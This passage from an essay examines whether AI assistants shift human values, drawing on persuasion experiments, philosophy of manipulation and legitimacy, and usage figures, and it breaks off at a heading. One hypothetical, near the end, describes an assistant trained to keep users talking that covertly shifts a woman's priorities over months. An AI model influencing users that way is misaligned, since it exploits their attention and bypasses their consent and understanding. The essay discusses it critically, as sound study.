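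One problem is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. People who give an unusually high or low rating one day tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. The small-talk ratings alone cannot rule this out, because upward and downward drift cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. The people who made small talk also had no reason to think again about the judge or the teacher. Five minutes of thinking about the teacher might have changed some ratings without any persuasion.

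Participants' views on punishment changed less. The chatbot had a modest overall effect on how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoers, which had disappeared two weeks later. Rahman and colleagues, who discuss this experiment, distinguish such changes of verdict from changes of values. A person who becomes more lenient towards the teacher may care as much as ever about children's welfare.

### Duties and consequences

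In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general change in how people judge harmful acts of any sort. They built two assistants on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that morality means following rules, so some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

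A single dilemma can't show which of these a person leans towards. Someone who refuses to throw one sailor overboard to save five others may object strongly to killing, or may just not care much about the five. Lyu and colleagues separated the two with a method called process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. This version uses twenty dilemmas. In ten of them, a harmful act does more good than bad, so duty forbids it but consequences favour it. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both count against it.

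Let U be the probability that consequences decide a person's answer, and D the probability that a duty not to harm decides it when consequences do not. The person should then reject the harmful act at these rates:

- when the harm is not worth it: U + (1 − U)D
- when the harm does more good than bad: (1 − U)D

U is the first rate minus the second, and D is the second rate divided by (1 − U). For example, a woman who rejects nine of the ten harms that are not worth it and six of the ten that are has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. D cannot be calculated for a perfect utilitarian, who rejects all of the first ten and none of the others, because U is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude a few such people, who may have been among those the utilitarian assistant had influenced most.

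In the first of Lyu and colleagues' two studies, 124 people answered the twenty dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the assistants, assigned at random, and answered again. Two weeks after that they answered alone once more. On the study's standardized scale, people who talked with the duty-based assistant rose from −0.23 to 0.60 on the duty score, then fell to 0.37 two weeks later. People who talked with the outcome-based assistant rose from −0.24 to 0.60 on the outcome score, then fell to 0.44. At least 70% of each rise remained after two weeks. The duty-based assistant didn't significantly change the outcome score, nor did the outcome-based assistant significantly change the duty score.

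Immediately after the conversations, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the duty score and 0.98 on the outcome score (effect size, d). With a difference of 0.90, the average person in one group scored higher than roughly 82% of the other group. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the outcome-based shift is more durable, because only the duty score fell significantly during those two weeks. This is weak evidence, since the two scores fell by similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.16 points. One significant decline and one non-significant decline do not show that the two differ.

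The second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group who answered the dilemmas without an assistant. Compared with that group, people scored higher on duty after talking with the duty-based assistant (d = 0.77) and higher on outcomes after talking with the outcome-based assistant (d = 0.67). This time, the duty-based assistant also lowered the outcome score, by about as much as it raised the duty score.

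Participants then rated eleven new policies that their local government might introduce, none of which they had discussed with the assistant. Lyu and colleagues estimated the effect of the duty-based assistant by multiplying how much it raised people's duty scores by how much less people with higher duty scores supported each policy. On a seven-point scale, this indirect effect was −0.52 for freedom of choice on abortion, −0.44 for mandatory vaccination, −0.31 for the use of torture on terrorists and −0.22 for a ban on private gun ownership. The shift was not consistently to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues explain it as reluctance to act. Voting for a new policy makes a person partly responsible for any harm it does, and people who think in terms of duties want to avoid that responsibility. The outcome-based assistant had no significant indirect effect on any policy, perhaps because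 people who agree to judge by consequences still disagree about what the consequences will be.

An indirect effect of −0.52 does not mean that the assistant lowered average support by half a point. The study randomly assigned which assistant people talked with, but not how strongly they disapproved of abortion. Religious people may both score higher on duty and oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to the score. Some of the smaller effects, including the one for guns, were barely distinguishable from zero. Participants also rated the policies immediately after the dilemmas, so the study does not show how long any change in their politics might last.

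A leaning towards duty or outcomes is broader than an attitude, since it affects a person's answers to many questions. But it isn't a value in Schwartz's sense either. Two nurses who both put benevolence first can disagree about whether to harm one patient to save five, and an assistant might persuade one to agree with the other without changing what either cares about most.

### A shift in priorities that faded by the next task

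Rahman and colleagues did measure values, using Schwartz's questionnaire. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on real dilemmas from Reddit, each setting personal interests against obligations to others. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In another, a 23-year-old man wants to move out, but he pays half the rent at home and looks after a younger sibling with a learning disability.

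Each participant dealt with three dilemmas, writing their advice on the first without help. Before advising on the second, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the case. Everyone dealt with the third without help. After each dilemma, they answered a different third of the 57-item questionnaire, so nobody saw the same item twice. The researchers instructed the assistants to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value, and the instructions named no values.

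The main measure was personal focus, a person's average score for personal values (openness and self-enhancement) minus their average for social values (conservation and self-transcendence). All four groups began with slightly more weight on the social values. After the conversations, personal focus rose in the three groups that had talked with an assistant. Compared with the group that only read, the rise was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini on the six-point questionnaire (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). Most of it came from self-enhancement, the wish for power and achievement. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, none of the three groups differed significantly from the readers.

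Participants still cared about others, as their raw scores for self-transcendence hardly changed. But they rated the questionnaire's items somewhat higher in general, so self-transcendence fell relative to the other values. Schwartz treats the relative score as the one that matters. Even so, it is fairer to say that participants gave ambition a higher priority for a few minutes than that they became selfish.

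It isn't clear what caused the shift. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards the individualistic values of rich Western countries, as earlier studies of their answers had found. Participants did reuse words and ideas from their conversations when they wrote their advice, but those who reused more did not shift more. Talking also took about four minutes longer than reading. The study cannot separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of extra thinking, so a person who asked good questions for ten minutes might have had the same effect.

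Another difference appeared only after the third dilemma. Some people rate certain values much higher than others, while other people rate all their values about the same. This variation between people shrank among participants who had talked with an assistant relative to those who had read, partly because it grew among the readers. Participants' rankings of their values did not become detectably more alike.

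### Changing values without AI

The fading would not have surprised psychologists. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 experiments that tried to change people's values between 1998 and 2019, and distinguishes temporary from long-term change. A song or a film can make people think about pleasure even if they rarely give it much importance, and they will probably score higher on hedonism than before if they fill in a questionnaire straight afterwards. For the change to last, the new priority has to become connected with their other beliefs and their behaviour. Russo and colleagues say that this is more likely when the influence is gradual and repeated, but that the psychological mechanisms remain unclear.

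The researchers in these 25 experiments used rather direct methods. Some asked participants to write down their reasons for holding a value, on the theory that people seldom question their values and have few arguments ready to defend them. Others confronted participants with unflattering facts about their priorities, or reminded them that they would die. In most of the experiments, the researchers tried to make people care more about others. Rahman and colleagues find it striking that their assistants had about as large an effect without naming any value or trying to change one.

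Evidence that such changes last is scarce even in experiments that don't involve AI. Of the 25 experiments, one measured values again after four weeks, another followed participants for three months, and the rest measured values only around the time of the experiment. The review also covers only peer-reviewed articles, and journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked. Hardly anyone has shown that a short session of any kind changes values permanently, so the lack of such proof for AI is not a special weakness of AI research.

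### Why two weeks in one study and minutes in another?

Lyu's and Teng's participants still showed effects after two weeks, but the shift that Rahman and colleagues found was gone by the next task. An obvious reason is that the first two teams built assistants to push people in a chosen direction, while Rahman and colleagues told theirs not to push.

But the teams also asked different questions at the end. Lyu's participants answered the same twenty dilemmas they had discussed with the assistant, and Teng's participants rated the same eight acts. Someone who concluded during the conversation that the judge had done nothing terrible could remember that conclusion two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues chose a two-week gap to limit the effect of memory, and they interpret the lasting scores as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. That may be right, but people can also keep twenty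 opinions for two weeks without judging a twenty-first case any differently. Rahman's participants faced a new dilemma each time and then described themselves in general terms, so a remembered answer is much less likely to be mistaken for a change in values.

The policy questions in Lyu's second study were new to participants, which is some evidence for a general change, but participants answered them straight away. No group in these experiments both waited two weeks and then faced new questions. To fill this gap, researchers could run a fairly cheap experiment in which people discuss ten dilemmas with the duty-based assistant, wait two weeks, and then answer ten new ones along with Schwartz's questionnaire. High duty scores on the new dilemmas would show that people had changed how they judge, and a different ranking of values on the questionnaire would show that they had changed what they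 value.

### Would a person have had the same effect?

None of these experiments put a human in the assistant's place. Lyu's first study compares two assistants with each other, and the second compares them with no conversation. Teng's experiment compares persuasion with small talk, and Rahman's compares talking to an AI with reading what an AI wrote. They show that talking with an assistant has effects, but a philosophy tutor who spent the same time defending duty might have changed people's scores just as much. Other researchers have tested assistants against human debaters, but on political opinions rather than values.

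Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people. They cite an earlier finding that conformity to other people's opinions wears off within about three days. But conformity experiments usually just tell participants what others think, while Teng's chatbot argued with people for five minutes, so the arguments rather than the AI might explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues also cite a half-hour session that involved no AI and still had an effect after four weeks.

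These effects are hard to compare with those of the Chinese politics textbooks, which moved students' views by 10–20% of a standard deviation. The gap between Lyu's two groups after two weeks was several times as large, but Lyu's participants had discussed the same dilemmas they were tested on, in a quiet experiment with nothing else competing for their attention. The Chinese students answered unfamiliar questions, and they had parents, friends and the internet to contradict the books. Nobody knows how much of the laboratory effect would last in a student's ordinary life.

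Deliberative polls are the closest human comparison, because citizens discussed with one another the same proposals that Hewitt's participants discussed with a model. On average, both groups shifted in similar directions, as the continuity view would predict. Only the polls reduced polarization, which counts somewhat against that view, but talking with one well-informed friend might not have reduced it either.

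### Months of ordinary use

People who use assistants in daily life bring their own problems, come back many times and have not agreed to take part in a study. Rahman and colleagues point out that people facing a decision of their own might have longer and more personal conversations, with larger effects. They call for studies of repeated use, which could show whether the shifts recur each time, weaken with familiarity or add up.

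The effects of many conversations could add up even if only a small part of each one lasts. Suppose each conversation moves someone 0.4 points towards personal focus on a six-point scale. If the whole shift fades each time, the person's values will be back where they started after 250 conversations. If 1% of each shift remains and nothing pushes back, they will have moved a full point, which would be a very large change. An experiment with 50 people in each group could not detect a lasting shift of 0.004 points, so the results so far are consistent with both cases. Russo and colleagues expect lasting change to come from gradual and repeated influence, so a single conversation is a poor test of it.

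Even a shift that fades completely can have lasting effects if someone makes a decision before it fades. A man who talks over a job offer while ambition is his top priority may accept it that evening and move to another city. He will still have the job when his priorities change back. If people adapt their values to their circumstances, as Schwartz thinks, after a few years in a competitive firm he may really value achievement more than he used to. A questionnaire straight after the conversation would detect only the temporary shift, and one a week later might not detect the influence at all.

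A field study would need to measure people's values before they began to rely on an assistant, then follow them for months alongside similar people who did not use one. Choosing the comparison group is the hard part, because people who take up assistants early may already value self-direction more than others, as people who stay in education do. Researchers could use the approach that worked for textbooks and television, for example by comparing schools in the same district that introduced an assistant in different years.

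A study of teenagers would be especially misleading without such a comparison. Russo and colleagues cite research on Israeli adolescents, who gave more weight to openness and self-enhancement as they grew older, and less to conservation and self-transcendence. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini moved adults in the same direction for a few minutes. A researcher who followed a class of fourteen-year-olds through two years of daily AI use would probably find a clear shift towards personal focus, but growing up might explain all of it.

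## Does it matter how, and with what aim, a value is changed?

Suppose a study found that using an AI assistant for two years made pupils care more about achievement and less about tradition. Some parents would be delighted and others upset, and the pupils would judge the change by their new values, so none of these reactions would show whether anything had gone wrong. One alternative is to call a value change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the person ends up caring about.

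The fourth premise of the continuity view is that if two influences work by the same means, every objection to one is also an objection to the other. If the acceptability of an influence depends on its aim as well as its means, that premise is false as it stands. The parity principle treats teaching and technology alike when other things are equal, so anyone applying it would also have to check whether their aims are alike.

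### Three people who came to love jazz

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann compares three people who came to love jazz. A friend who loved jazz took Daniel to a concert, where he fell asleep, but he suspected he was missing something. He spent several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, until he loved the music as his friend did. Elsa joined a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses drugs and elaborate psychological techniques to produce it in its members. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a video site shows next, kept suggesting videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later Finley was obsessed, reading books about jazz and going to concerts.

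A love of jazz is a smaller thing than a value in Schwartz's sense, but it is a useful example because hardly anyone objects to it. So whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must be in how she came to love the music.

Ammann asks how far the person determined the process themselves, and especially whether they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel passes easily, because nobody made him listen and he could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to decide what followed. Finley falls between them. Finley didn't go looking for jazz, the site's choices served the company's income more than anyone's wish for new experiences, and such sites can encourage compulsive watching. But Finley remained much freer to stop than Elsa did. Ammann finds Finley's case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate,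 and she allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

Daniel could not yet appreciate what he was looking for, so his old tastes gave him little reason to look. He started for reasons that the philosopher Agnes Callard calls "proleptic", which means he acted on a vague sense of something good that he hoped to understand properly later. Without such reasons, it would be hard to see how anyone could rationally set out to acquire a new value.

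Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes procedures. An election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins. She accepts that requiring legitimacy rules out some good changes, because she fears that dropping the requirement would lead to much worse ones. For example, pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful would not meet this requirement, unless it somehow involved a process that was legitimate for everyone affected.

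She offers the test as a starting point and says that parenting and education still have to be worked through. Both are hard cases. A four-year-old whose father makes her share her toys didn't choose the lesson and can't stop it, so the test, read literally, puts her closer to Elsa than to Daniel. Yet few people would call the lesson illegitimate.

One possible repair is to look at how control changes over time. Parents begin with nearly all the control and normally give it up over fifteen or twenty years, until their child can reject anything they taught. Cult recruits arrive with their freedom and gradually lose it. If the direction of change matters more than the starting point, the test allows ordinary parenting but still rules out cults. We can also ask whether, after a year of using an AI assistant, a person finds it easier or harder to disagree with it or do without it.

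### Looking at a value's history

Philosophers have asked a similar question about autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own life. John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) groups the usual conditions for autonomy under competence, which includes the ability to reason and exercise self-control, and authenticity, which requires that the values a person acts on are truly their own.

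Authenticity is the harder condition to explain. Harry Frankfurt influentially proposed that a desire is someone's own if they want to be moved by it. A smoker's craving fails this test if she wishes it had no power over her. But the test does not account for how someone came to approve of a desire. Elsa is glad to love jazz after the cult has changed her, and the cult may have produced her gladness as well as her love. Asking whether she also approves of her gladness raises the same doubt about that further approval, and there is no obvious place to stop.

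Christman and Alfred Mele responded that whether someone is autonomous now depends on how they came to be as they are. Christman's test is roughly whether the person would have resisted that process if they had paid attention to it with undistorted judgement. Elsa's conversion fails this test even though she is happy with it. Somebody still has to decide what counts as distortion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is unclear whether adding a history avoids the problems of approaches like Frankfurt's, and any plausible account must count most adults as autonomous. Those adults all got their values partly from other people, so an outside source can't be enough to disqualify a value.

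### What makes an influence manipulative?

Calling Elsa's treatment manipulation seems right, but philosophers disagree about what the word means. Robert Noggle surveys their definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Most people distinguish manipulation from both force and rational persuasion, but much harmless influence that isn't manipulation, such as music at a wedding, is also neither. A working definition is influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's judgement, often without their noticing.

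Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition fits a surgeon who persuades patients to have an operation by mentioning its 90% survival rate instead of its 10% death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that it fits nagging and guilt trips badly, because those are hard not to notice. The definition can also count too much as manipulation. A girl who comes to care about service because her aunt is a nurse may never notice the influence, but her aunt hasn't manipulated her.

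Noggle's own account treated manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that violates what the manipulator considers the proper standards, for example by making them more frightened than the danger warrants. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails where it matters most. Noggle later considered the rival view that manipulation is pressure short of force. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he accepts that each view covers only some of the clear cases and tries to show that they belong together.

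The idea that manipulation is trickery is hard to apply to AI. A person who exaggerates a danger knows how frightened the listener ought to be. A recommender system may contain no estimate of that, and the engineers who built it may not know which videos it is offering Finley. Either systems like this can't manipulate anyone, or manipulation doesn't require anyone to know what the right response would be. The working definition allows the second answer, because a process can exploit a weakness that nobody has identified.

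### Young birds and poultry

In *The Abolition of Man*, the literary scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis (1944) was more interested in the person doing the influencing. He began with a school English textbook whose writers told pupils that a man who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing his own feelings. According to Lewis, a boy who reads this thinks he is doing his English homework, but he picks up an assumption rather than a theory. Ten years later, when he has forgotten where it came from, the assumption will incline him to one side of a controversy that he never recognized as one. Lewis suspected that the writers hardly knew what they were doing either.

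Lewis's central comparison is between a Roman father and a modern teacher. The father tells his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. He believes it, and the ideal applies to him as much as to the boy. The teacher might consider such talk empty but still think it useful to other people for young men to feel that way. Lewis thought the teacher would be doing something entirely different even if he used the father's exact words. The father initiates his son, as grown birds teach young birds to fly, while the teacher conditions his pupil, as a poultry-keeper raises chickens for purposes they know nothing about.

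The difference depends on a standard that binds both sides. Lewis called it the Tao, Chinese for "the Way", which he used as shorthand for an objective moral order. He believed that Plato, Aristotle, the Stoics, Christians and the sages of India and China had all recognized it.

C. S. Lewis expected future "Conditioners" to differ from earlier educators in two ways. First, they would have far more power. Educational plans had mostly failed until then because mothers, nurses and children were too obstinate to follow them. Lewis was thankful for this, since John Locke, for example, had wanted children to have leaky shoes and no talent for poetry. But Lewis thought such obstinacy would not stop a state with an effective science of the mind.

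He thought the other difference mattered more. People who can produce any conscience they like can't consult conscience about which one to produce, because conscience is what they are deciding on. If they ask whether they have a duty to preserve the sense of duty, they are already relying on that sense to answer. He concluded that they can only go by whatever they happen to want. The claim about power applies only above some threshold, but the claim about the Conditioners' moral status would hold even if they influenced only one child.

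### If no standard stands above everyone

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, because people who build advanced AI may end up in something like the Conditioners' position. He asks what happens to the argument if there is no objective moral order. In that case, the Roman father is passing on an ideal he happens to favour, so he is a poultry-keeper too, as are teachers, friends, artists and anyone who posts opinions online. They have less power than the Conditioners, but that doesn't give them any more right to use it.

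Carlsmith takes this as a sign that Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. He also objects that the argument relies on fear. The prospect that all influence is tyranny without objective morality may be dreadful, but that is no evidence that objective morality exists.

Influencing people only in ways that their own values already support could be a safeguard for adults with settled priorities, but it doesn't work for small children. A small child has no settled view about whether sharing is admirable, so the parents have to form part of the child's character themselves. Adults are partly unformed too. Carlsmith describes people as both clay and potters to one another, and thinks that friendship, love and art would be impossible if nobody ever shaped what anybody else cared about.

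He says he has no systematic account of which influences are acceptable, but he names four things that make a difference:

- whether the person consented to an interaction that might change their values
- whether they understood what they were getting into
- whether they were free not to take part
- by what route the influence reached them.

To explain the last one, he compares a set of thought experiments with gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust a neural network's internal settings during training. Both would change his brain, but he is generally willing to let people try the thought experiments on him and very unwilling to let them do anything like gradient descent, even to instill the same moral view.

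None of these criteria depends on whether objective morality exists. Carlsmith observes that even if Christianity were true, Christians wouldn't be obliged to support inquisitions. Lewis's contrast doesn't capture what is wrong with an inquisition. An inquisitor can sincerely believe his creed and live by it, so he isn't outside the standard he imposes, but his sincerity doesn't justify using force, and his victims still have every reason to object.

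The criteria also have exceptions. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children, and a dart containing a drug that would make him permanently kind. Carlsmith considers it permissible to fire the dart without the Nazi's consent, because it would be permissible to shoot him with a gun. This is justified because the Nazi is about to commit murder, not because his values are different. It would be wrong to fire the dart at someone who peacefully collects paperclips in her garden, even if her values were much stranger than his.

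A modest version of Lewis's test can be applied without the Tao. To pass, people who influence someone's values must be willing to apply the same standard to themselves and able to tell that person what they are doing and why. The sincere father passes, but the teacher who finds patriotic deaths convenient fails, since he could hardly explain his reasons to the boy and still persuade him. This is less than Lewis wanted, but it preserves his distinction between the two kinds of influence without requiring agreement about the foundations of ethics.

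### Answering back

Habermas considered the position of the person affected, objecting that a child can dispute her upbringing but not her genes. He made this argument in a 2001 lecture at Marburg (*Will we be the authors of our lives?*, Times Higher Education).

Habermas argued that upbringing takes place through communication. A mother who urges her daughter to practise the piano is talking to somebody who will eventually be able to reply. If the parents had selected genes for musical talent instead, they would have acted on their daughter without addressing her. She could refuse to play, but she couldn't have taken part in their decision. Habermas feared that she might then no longer see herself as the sole author of her life. He also thought that she and her designers could never become equals, as parents and grown-up children normally do, because she could never exchange roles with them.

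Critics have attacked both halves of the contrast. Some deny that genes could settle a person's future so firmly. Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* objects that socialization isn't addressed to a listener either, because it begins at birth, when the infant understands nothing. A defender of Habermas can answer that children become able to reply later, and that a good upbringing leaves room for them to do so. But then an upbringing harsh enough to leave no room would have to be classed with genetic intervention, however much talking it involved. *Genetic enhancement as care or as domination?* (2005) finds that both Habermas and the school of the political philosopher John Rawls make a related demand, that parents moderate their expectations of their children.

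A user can also object to what an assistant tells her, and it often gives way, sometimes too readily. In a family, though, an objection can both free the daughter from a view she was taught and change her father's mind, so that he treats her younger brother differently. A user who wins an argument with an assistant changes the rest of that conversation. She may also be able to rate the answer, and the provider may use the rating. But she doesn't talk with the people who decided what the training would reward, and she usually doesn't know what they decided.

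The assistant therefore falls on both sides of Habermas's line. She can reply to what it tells her, but largely not to the design behind it, much as she couldn't reply to her parents' choice of genes. Unlike her genes, though, the design isn't part of her body, and she can close the app.

### One change of heart by four routes

Marian, a 42-year-old solicitor with two children, works most weekends. A year later she has turned down a partnership, and she now puts her family ahead of her career in other decisions too. In Schwartz's terms, she now ranks benevolence above achievement. This change could have come about in several ways.

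An old friend who had cut his own hours some years earlier might have told her over a few dinners that her children would soon leave home. She replied that her salary paid for their school, he said they would rather have her, and in the end she agreed. Or she might have heard a sermon on the parable of the rich man who decided to build bigger barns and died that same night. She couldn't interrupt the minister, but she thought about the sermon for weeks and discussed it with her husband.

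She might instead have asked an assistant for the best case for the partnership and the best case for shorter hours, questioned the weak points in each, and made up her mind after several evenings.

In the last version, she began using a different assistant for work emails, one whose training had rewarded long conversations. When it mentioned her children, she kept typing past midnight, so it mentioned them more often, and her priorities shifted over the months. Nobody at the provider was trying to make her care more about her family. If she had been childless and anxious about status, the same training would have led the assistant to dwell on her career.

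| Test | Friend | Sermon | Assistant asked for both sides | Assistant trained to keep users talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did she direct the change, and could she stop it? | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Less and less |
| Would she have accepted the process if she had paid attention to it? | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Was the influence hidden? | No | No | Perhaps a slight tilt | Yes |
| Did it use trickery or pressure? | Only if he laid on guilt | Only if he laid on fear | No | In effect, though nobody planned it |
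| Does the standard bind whoever exerts the influence? | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Did she consent to it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only to help with emails |
| Did she understand what she was getting into? | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Was she free to leave? | Yes | Yes, at some social cost | Yes | Yes, but against a growing habit |
| By what route did it work? | Reasons | Reasons, a story and a ritual | Reasons | Whatever held her attention |
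| Could she answer back? | Yes, and she might have changed his mind | Only afterwards | Yes, within the conversation | Yes, but replying prolonged the conversation |

The assistant trained to keep users talking does badly on nearly every test. The assistant that gave both sides does almost as well as the friend, and on several points better than the sermon. The results therefore don't depend on whether the influence comes from a human or an AI. A telephone psychic who charges by the minute and notices that Marian stays on the line when he mentions her children fails in the same way as the first assistant. Elsa's cult, which used no computer, is another human example. A minister who had lost his faith but found that guilt increased donations would also fail several of the tests.

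Lewis's test comes closest to separating people from machines. Marian's friend lives by the advice he gives, but an assistant has no career to sacrifice and no children to neglect, so a standard about work and family can't bind it in the same way. One could instead apply the test to the people at the provider, who are in roughly the Roman father's position if they would want an assistant to treat them as this one treats its users. But an assistant that sets out both cases isn't urging a standard on Marian, any more than a library is, so it's doubtful that the test applies.

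There is experimental evidence for the "slight tilt". The assistants in Rahman's experiment were instructed to help people think without recommending anything, but participants still gave more weight to personal success for a few minutes afterwards. An assistant like that might have nudged Marian towards the partnership without anyone intending it. An influence isn't manipulation just because it goes unnoticed; otherwise the nurse's example to her niece would be manipulation too. It makes more sense to treat such a tilt as a fault that the provider should look for and correct. A provider that knew about the tilt and kept it because it was good for business would be much harder to excuse.

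Aim can matter even when the words are identical. Suppose that one evening both assistants gave Marian exactly the same reply. By the continuity view's fourth premise, any objection to one reply would be an objection to the other. But if the best thing for her had been to stop typing and ring her sister, the two assistants might have behaved quite differently. The one she had asked for both sides could have told her so, whereas the other had been trained away from replies that ended the conversation. An aim affects what an influence would do when the goal conflicts with the person's interests, and we can't learn that from a single transcript. The premise would have to be that influences are open to the same objections if they share both their means and their aim. That version is more plausible, but it no longer shows that an assistant is acceptable merely because it talks like a friend.

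The same tests apply to people and AI, but they are harder to use on AI. Marian has known her friend for twenty years and can see whether he goes home at six. Members of a congregation talk about their minister. People do hide their motives, and confidence tricksters can do it for years, but everyone has some practice at spotting hidden motives. The two assistants might seem equally kind and well informed to Marian, and the evidence that would tell them apart is in the provider's training records. In Teng's experiment, participants could read everything the chatbot wrote about the judge and the teacher, but not the researchers' instructions telling it which way to push.

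## Does scale make the difference?

The assistant that kept Marian typing past midnight changed one solicitor's priorities. The same assistant would have been talking to a great many other people that evening, and for some critics this is the main reason why AI isn't just another friend or minister. They call it scale, but the word covers four quantities that don't rise and fall together:

- the number of people an influence reaches
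- the cost of each conversation
- the hours each person spends in contact with it
- the amount of information it delivers per minute.

A national radio station reaches millions of people at almost no cost per listener, but it can't converse with any of them. A monastery may have only a dozen novices, but they spend all their waking hours there. Anyone who claims that scale sets AI apart therefore has to say which quantity they mean, such as the number of people reached or the time spent with each, and whether AI exceeds other influences on that measure.

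### How many people, for how long, about what?

AI assistants reach far more people than any friend does. OpenAI told reporters in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025. According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, which gives both figures, monthly counts shouldn't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly one. Adding the figures together would count many people more than once, because they use more than one assistant.

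The time people spend with AI is harder to establish. OpenAI claims that people spend four times as long on ChatGPT as on the next largest AI app, but doesn't say how long that is. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. Someone who talked with an assistant for 14 minutes every day would spend 85 hours a year doing so, while an English child spends more than a thousand hours a year at school. Most people probably still spend far more time with ordinary culture than with AI.

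Some people rely on an assistant much more heavily than that. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who kept asking whether their spending, dating or career choices were all right, in conversations of ten to more than 200 exchanges. They often adopted the AI's verdicts as their own standards.

Most conversations have little to do with values. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as getting a task done and 11% as expressing something, usually personal reflection, exploration or play. To study personal guidance, Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. About 6% qualified, according to the University of Michigan's *People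 are asking AI models for life advice*. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

Relationship advice is therefore less than 1% of all conversations. Personal guidance as a whole makes up 6%. If ChatGPT's users resembled Claude's and had only one conversation a week each, they would ask for personal guidance about 72 million times a week. The share may be growing, since Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports a steady fall in work messages on consumer accounts between July 2024 and December 2025.

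Personal guidance isn't always about moral questions, though. A question about whether to rest a sore knee is a request for personal guidance. A request for help with a eulogy may not be, although it probably has more to do with values.

### AI against champion debaters

Reach would matter less if assistants were poor persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that tested AI against skilled and well-paid humans, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

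In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade people by giving them information.

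The human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues by vote, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. A four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants selected the best members of the public. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The randomly chosen members of the public could earn a £10 bonus, while every other group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's results.

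| Persuader | Hourly pay | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 points |
| AI | – | about 13 points |

Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% in the human groups. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and none exceeded the AI average.

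In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some talked with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, and others talked with Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the control group, talking with a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6p, and talking with Claude increased it by 21.3p.

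Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the same proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1, and their earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. This result is the most relevant to values, because if the AI had made people care more about distant children, some of the extra generosity should have survived.

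### Why the AI won

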